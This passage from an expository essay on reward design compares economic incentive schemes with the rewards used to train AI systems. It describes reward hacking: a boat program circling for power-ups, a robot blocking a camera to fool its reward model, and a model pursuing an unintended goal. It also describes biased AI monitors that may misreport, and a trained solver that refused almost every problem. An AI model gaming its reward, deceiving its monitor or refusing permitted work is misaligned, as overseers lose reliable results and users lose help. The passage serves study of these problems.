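The designer often cannot write down a correct reward, so she uses a *proxy reward*, a measured reward that stands in for what she wants. In one boat-racing game, the proxy gave points for collecting power-ups, and the program learned to spin in circles collecting them instead of following the track.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to improve. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward under policy π, and J₂(π) that of the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

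J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are *unhackable* if switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower the true one.

A robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner, illustrates the definition. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both other rooms, so the proxy and the owner's reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

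This changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9 earns a proxy reward of only 0.9 but is worth 1.9 to the owner, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Suppose a set of policies contains an *open set*, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities differ only slightly from that one. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies in the set identically, unless one of the rewards treats them all as equal. The set of all policies contains an open set, and so does the set of policies that come close to the highest proxy reward. The theorem therefore still applies if the designer assumes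 that training will find a good policy.

The proof is simplest if a policy can toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two other policies. If the proxy and the true reward are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same score, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. We can rescale the rewards so that the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Suppose another policy scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward. A fair coin toss between the best and worst policies scores 0.5 on both. It therefore scores lower than the other policy on the proxy but higher on the true reward, which makes the rewards hackable. Unhackable rewards must therefore give each policy equal proxy and true scores after this rescaling.

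Lagziel and Lehrer's impossibility proof for two agents also compares a gamble with an alternative, but they vary the market, while Skalse and colleagues can hold the environment fixed and vary the policy. A designer who can write down the true reward has an unhackable reward with real incentives, whereas Lagziel and Lehrer's principal already measures exactly what she wants and still has no scheme that works in every market. Unhackability is more demanding in one respect, because the proxy must rank every pair of policies correctly, not just identify the best one.

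The result is more hopeful for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues claimed that every reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to it and doesn't rank all policies as equal, provided at least two policies visit states and actions with different frequencies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the policies' visit frequencies don't all lie on one line. Two policies are not enough, for example, because a proxy that ranks them the same way as the true reward is equivalent to it, one that ranks them the opposite way is hackable, and one that ranks them as equal is useless.

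Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, even though training would never find that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the definition too restrictive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that it is strict, and in one result applies it to only two policies, the trained one and a reference. A hackable proxy doesn't always cause harm in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and co-authors, who built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five of them.

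### Dividing a team's value among programmed agents

With several agents, the designer also has to divide the credit. In *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems* (2013), Jason Marden and Adam Wierman studied problems in which programmed agents choose among resources, as when sensors choose which areas to watch. Each area produces a value that depends on which sensors watch it, and the designer wants the highest total value. Her reward rule must be *local*, so a sensor's reward from an area depends only on that area's value and on which sensors watch it. It must also be *budget-balanced*, so the sensors watching an area share exactly the value they produce there. Marden and Wierman proved that no rule that meets both conditions makes the best allocation an equilibrium in every such problem.

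A small example shows why. Suppose an area produces a value of 1 whether one or two sensors watch it.

1. If Sensors A and B both watch this area, they share 1, so at least one of them gets 0.5 or more. Say it is A.
2. Now suppose B can watch only this area, while A can also watch a second area worth 0.4. The best allocation puts them in different areas, for a total of 1.4.
3. Sensor A then earns 0.4, but would earn at least 0.5 by joining B. The best allocation is therefore not an equilibrium.

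If the rule favours B, the same argument works with the sensors' roles exchanged. The designer could instead pay each sensor only what it adds. A would then gain nothing by joining B and would stay where it is. But two sensors in the first area would both get nothing, since neither adds to what the other produces. The rule would therefore no longer be budget-balanced.

This is close to the market result, because the designer must choose one rule for many problems and has a limited total to divide, but the cause is different. The sensor example needs only two moderate values, 1 and 0.4, whereas the market proof needs returns without an upper limit. A sensor that joins another takes a share of value it did not create, while in Lagziel and Lehrer's model one firm's choice has no effect on another's return. The total reward also varies with what the sensors produce, as in Holmström's teams, instead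 of being fixed. A designer of programmed agents can often drop budget balance, because the agents' rewards are just numbers that nobody has to pay.

### One bounded reward for many video games

The closest practical parallel to a universal scheme comes from Atari video games. In 2015, Mnih and co-authors trained the DQN learning algorithm on many of these games with the same settings. Because scores differ enormously between games, they *clipped* every reward, counting anything above 1 as 1 and anything below −1 as −1.

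In most of the games, clipping leads the program to maximise how often it scores instead of how many points it earns, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explained in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can bring 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts as 1, the same as eating a pellet. A program choosing between one such ghost and two pellets therefore prefers the pellets.

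Like DQN, the truncated scheme cuts off results at a bound chosen in advance, but it applies the bound to a firm's whole result for the period. DQN clipped each reward separately and then added them up, so the total could still grow without limit. The truncated scheme needs a bound because the principal cannot pay out more than a fixed sum. The designer of a game-playing program can set rewards of any size, but large ones disrupt learning. DQN uses a neural network to predict future rewards, and larger prediction errors cause larger changes to the network. Changes that are too large undo what the network has learned, while ones that are too small make it learn very slowly.

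Van Hasselt and colleagues' solution, *Pop-Art*, learns the scale of the rewards during training. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the totals the network tries to predict, and trains the network on (total − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that existing predictions stay the same. Suppose the network predicts 5 for some state when μ is 0 and σ is 1. If μ rises to 50 and σ to 100, Pop-Art changes the network's output from 5 to −0.45, which still represents a prediction of 5 because −0.45 × 100 + 50 = 5.

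Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN trained on clipped rewards with a version that used Pop-Art and unclipped rewards on 57 games. Pop-Art did at least as well on 32 of them, with a median difference of only 0.4% in its favour. It changed the program's behaviour more than the typical score. In Ms. Pac-Man, the program with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot a mothership, which brings many points and advances the game to the next level. But it scored less in the long run than the clipped program, which shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that both programs were too short-sighted, because their discount factor of 0.99 made them ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. An undistorted reward can therefore do worse than a distorted one if the program doesn't look far enough ahead.

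*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one program to play all 57 Atari games. With Pop-Art, its median score was 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with the original ones. Without Pop-Art, the figures were about 60% and close to zero. Instead of clipping rewards, *Return-based Scaling* (2021) divides errors by a scale that it estimates from past returns. It also describes non-linear transformations that compress large errors more than small ones. But it found that clipping gave a much higher mean score than the alternatives, probably because scoring often is a good way to score highly in many Atari games. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes more generally that many programs train on a different objective from the one researchers use to evaluate them.

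*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) isolated the effect of reward scale by multiplying all rewards in a simple game called Catch by a constant, which doesn't change the best policy. The table shows the average score over 12 runs, divided by the same constant.

| Rewards multiplied by | Standard algorithm | Same algorithm with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
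| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Two rewards can be equivalent in theory but produce completely different policies in practice. Pop-Art solved the problem for very large rewards but not for very small ones.

Pop-Art works like a linear scheme whose bound adjusts to the results. Lagziel and Lehrer's principal cannot adjust her bound this way, because there is only one period and she must announce her scheme before it begins. If she had several periods and updated the bound M from past returns, firms might have a reason to influence M.

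### Agents with preferences of their own

A reward may have to compete with preferences that an AI system has already acquired in training. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) develops a theory for AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know. In its two constructions for reward design, the right action is a number θ that the acting agents can see but the designer can't. An agent with bias b prefers θ + b, and the agent and the designer each have a loss that grows with the square of the distance between the action taken and the one they prefer.

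The first construction *couples* the rewards of two agents, so that each one's reward depends on the other's action. It requires the designer to know a curve that links the two biases, b₂ = f(b₁), on which b₂ falls as b₁ rises and both are zero together. The agents then lean in opposite directions. For any positive number η, Bergemann and colleagues give rewards, based only on the difference between the two actions, under which the only equilibrium is

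a₁ = θ − η(b₂ − b₁)/2 and a₂ = θ + η(b₂ − b₁)/2.

By choosing a small η, the designer can bring both actions as close to θ as she likes.

If the biases are exact opposites, the formula reduces to a penalty for disagreement. Each agent loses (1/η − 1)/2 times the squared difference between their actions. Suppose the biases are 3 and −3. Without the penalty, the agents choose θ + 3 and θ − 3, and the designer's total loss is 18. With the penalty and η = 0.1, they choose θ + 0.3 and θ − 0.3, and her loss is 0.18. Their actions stay centred on θ because their incentives to move balance only there. If both chose θ + 1, for example, the second agent would be further from its preferred action than the first and would have a stronger incentive to move.

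The result depends on the link between the biases. If the designer uses the same penalty but the biases are actually 3 and −1, the agents choose θ + 1.2 and θ + 0.8. If both biases are 3, both agents choose θ + 3 and incur no penalty. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not lie on a known curve, and leave open how to couple rewards in that case.

Like the linear relative scheme, these rewards depend on a difference between agents. But both agents lose when they disagree, so their total reward isn't fixed, and the penalty has no upper limit. The designer can use such penalties because rewards need not cost her anything, so the limit that causes the impossibility in markets doesn't apply.

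The second construction lets an AI monitor choose the reward. The monitor knows the acting agent's bias b but not θ, and has its own bias w. If it sets a reward of −2(b − w)a for each action a, the agent chooses θ + w. With b = 0.3 and w = 0.1, the human's loss falls from 0.09 to 0.01. But if the agent had no bias, the monitor would add one. If the agent's bias is 0.3 with probability p and zero otherwise, then for p below 1/9, the human's expected loss is lower without the monitor's reward.

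To stop the monitor from pursuing its own preference, the human can limit it to a menu of rewards, one for each possible value of b. Each reward cancels the bias that the monitor reports, but also makes two far-off actions attractive to the agent if the report is wrong. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the far-off actions are −0.8 and 1.8. If the monitor reports b as 0.2 instead of 0.3, the agent chooses θ + 0.1, as the monitor wants, when θ is below 0.9, but chooses 1.8 when θ is above 0.9. The monitor's expected loss is then 0.056, compared with 0.01 if it reports truthfully. Bergemann and colleagues proved that if w has a known limit and the far-off actions are extreme enough for that limit, the monitor always reports truthfully and the agent chooses θ.

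Under this menu, honest mistakes cause large losses. If the monitor's estimate of b is wrong by 0.02, the agent takes a far-off action in 2% of cases, and the human's expected loss is about 0.014. That is more than she lost when a well-informed monitor with a bias of 0.1 could choose any reward. Bergemann and colleagues have not yet tested either construction on trained systems.

### Rewards for a solver and an auditor

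In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested rewards for two language models. The *solver* writes a program for a given problem or declines to answer. The *auditor* either looks for a test that the program will fail or lets the program pass.

In their simplest model, the solver gets some benefit Ω from a bad answer, and loses an amount L compared with a good answer if the auditor catches it. The auditor gets C for catching a bad answer, pays A for each audit and pays a further P for flagging a good one. In equilibrium,

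portion of good answers = (C − A)/(C + P), and portion of answers audited = Ω/L.

For example, if C = 1, A = 0.2, P = 0.6, Ω = 0.5 and L = 2, half the answers are good and the auditor checks a quarter of all answers. If the designer doubles the solver's penalty L to 4, half the answers are still good, but the auditor checks an eighth of all answers. To get more good answers, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. Raising C to 3 increases the share of good answers to 78%.

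Agarwal and colleagues point out that training doesn't generally settle at this equilibrium, so they let the rewards change during training. A separate algorithm chose one of eight sets of rewards, trained both models with it for a while, measured the results on other problems and chose again. It scored correct answers highest, followed by mistakes that the auditor caught, then refusals, and scored undetected mistakes far below the rest.

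They tested this by training a model of 7 billion parameters once with each method. On 200 problems outside the training data, with eight attempts at each, wrong answers fell from 61.9% of attempts to 28.6%. Wrong answers ended at 60.8% and 59.8% under two fixed sets of rewards for the solver and auditor, and at 62.2% when only the solver was trained.

A solver can avoid wrong answers by refusing to answer, and in a separate run that rewarded refusals, a solver trained alone refused almost everything. Refusals don't explain the whole improvement in the main experiment, because the answers the solver did give were also more often correct. But on 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the solver refused much more often. It answered 56.75% of them incorrectly, compared with 84% for the solver trained with a fixed reward for correctness, but it also solved fewer problems. By the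 designers' own table of values, its results there were worse than the original model's.

With one run per method, luck in training could account for part of the difference. The published error ranges reflect the choice of problems, not variation between runs. The comparison also covers only two fixed sets of rewards, so another fixed set might work as well.

### Exaggerated rewards for a language model

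Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, showed that a designer who knows exactly what a user wants may still do better with a different reward. When designers adjust a language model to a reward, they usually also penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour, so that it continues to write fluently. The adjusted model then gives each response with a probability proportional to

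(original probability) × exp(reward/β),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to the original.

Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these at 1 and 2. With β = 1 and the user's own values as rewards, the model gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time, and the user's average value is 1.23. If the designer uses rewards of 0 and 3 instead, the model gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, and the average rises to 1.69.

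Wang and colleagues proved that if rewards must lie between 0 and some bound B, the best reward gives B to every response whose value is above a threshold and 0 to every response whose value is below it. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up with, because making one response more likely makes others less likely, and this helps the user exactly when that response is better than the average. In the example, the threshold is 1.69, which lies between the two values.

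In the March 2016 draft of *Reward Schemes*, Lagziel and Lehrer ruled out jumps like this for a scheme that must give firms the right dominant strategy in every market within a bound. Wang and colleagues can use a jump because they set a new threshold for each prompt, based on a sample of the model's own responses. Their model is also penalised for changing its behaviour, so it doesn't maximise reward alone, and the exaggerated reward compensates for this.

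The experiments used ten sampled responses to set each threshold and replaced the jump with a steep curve. Two existing methods, ARGS and controlled decoding, applied the rewards while the model was writing, without retraining it. The table shows average scores for one model on prompts from the discussion site Reddit. The unadjusted model scored 2.95.

| Reward used | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
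|---|---|---|
| User's estimated values | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| The same values, capped at B | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Steep curve around the sample average | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Steep curve around the calculated threshold | 3.40 | 3.37 |

Capping alone slightly improved results with one method but worsened them with the other, because it removed distinctions between the best responses. The calculated threshold also gave the highest scores in the other settings that Wang and colleagues report.

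These scores are themselves a proxy, because they come from the same kind of learned reward model that steered the responses. Wang and colleagues also asked another language model, GPT-4, to compare pairs of responses. On average, it rated the new responses as better or equal in 67% to 70% of cases, depending on the alternative. But two equally good methods would also produce a rate of 67% if a third of the comparisons were ties and each side won half of the rest. Without separate figures for wins and ties, this check can't establish that readers would prefer the new responses.

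### How trained programs differ from paid agents

Lagziel and Lehrer's principal observes exactly the returns she cares about, but a designer often observes only a proxy, which a program can raise without achieving the goal. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model. They also describe experiments in which the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In the markets with a known bound, a steeper linear scheme only strengthens the incentive to choose well, but when the proxy is flawed, a stronger incentive can make the outcome worse, as with the teacher whose bonus depends only on test scores.

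Equilibrium is also a less reliable guide to the outcome of training. Firms in the model calculate their best choice, while a training algorithm changes a policy in many small steps and may settle on a poor one or never settle. Skalse and colleagues therefore define hackability without assuming that training finds the best policy. A better training algorithm can suddenly change an agent's behaviour even though the reward stays the same. One such algorithm trained a simulated running robot to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator.

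Finally, a trained program need not pursue its reward. Agarwal and colleagues say that a reward gives a model an incentive only in the sense that training makes some behaviour more likely. They do not claim that the model thinks about rewards. Bergemann and colleagues treat a system's preferences as unknown partly because it may consistently pursue a different goal from the one its designers specified. Suppose a program earns a reward for reaching a coin, which lies at the far right of every training level. The program may learn to reach the coin or to go right, and both policies earn the same reward. A fund manager offered more money for the coin would look for it, but raising the program's reward does not separate the two policies. The designer can separate them by moving the coin in some of the training levels.
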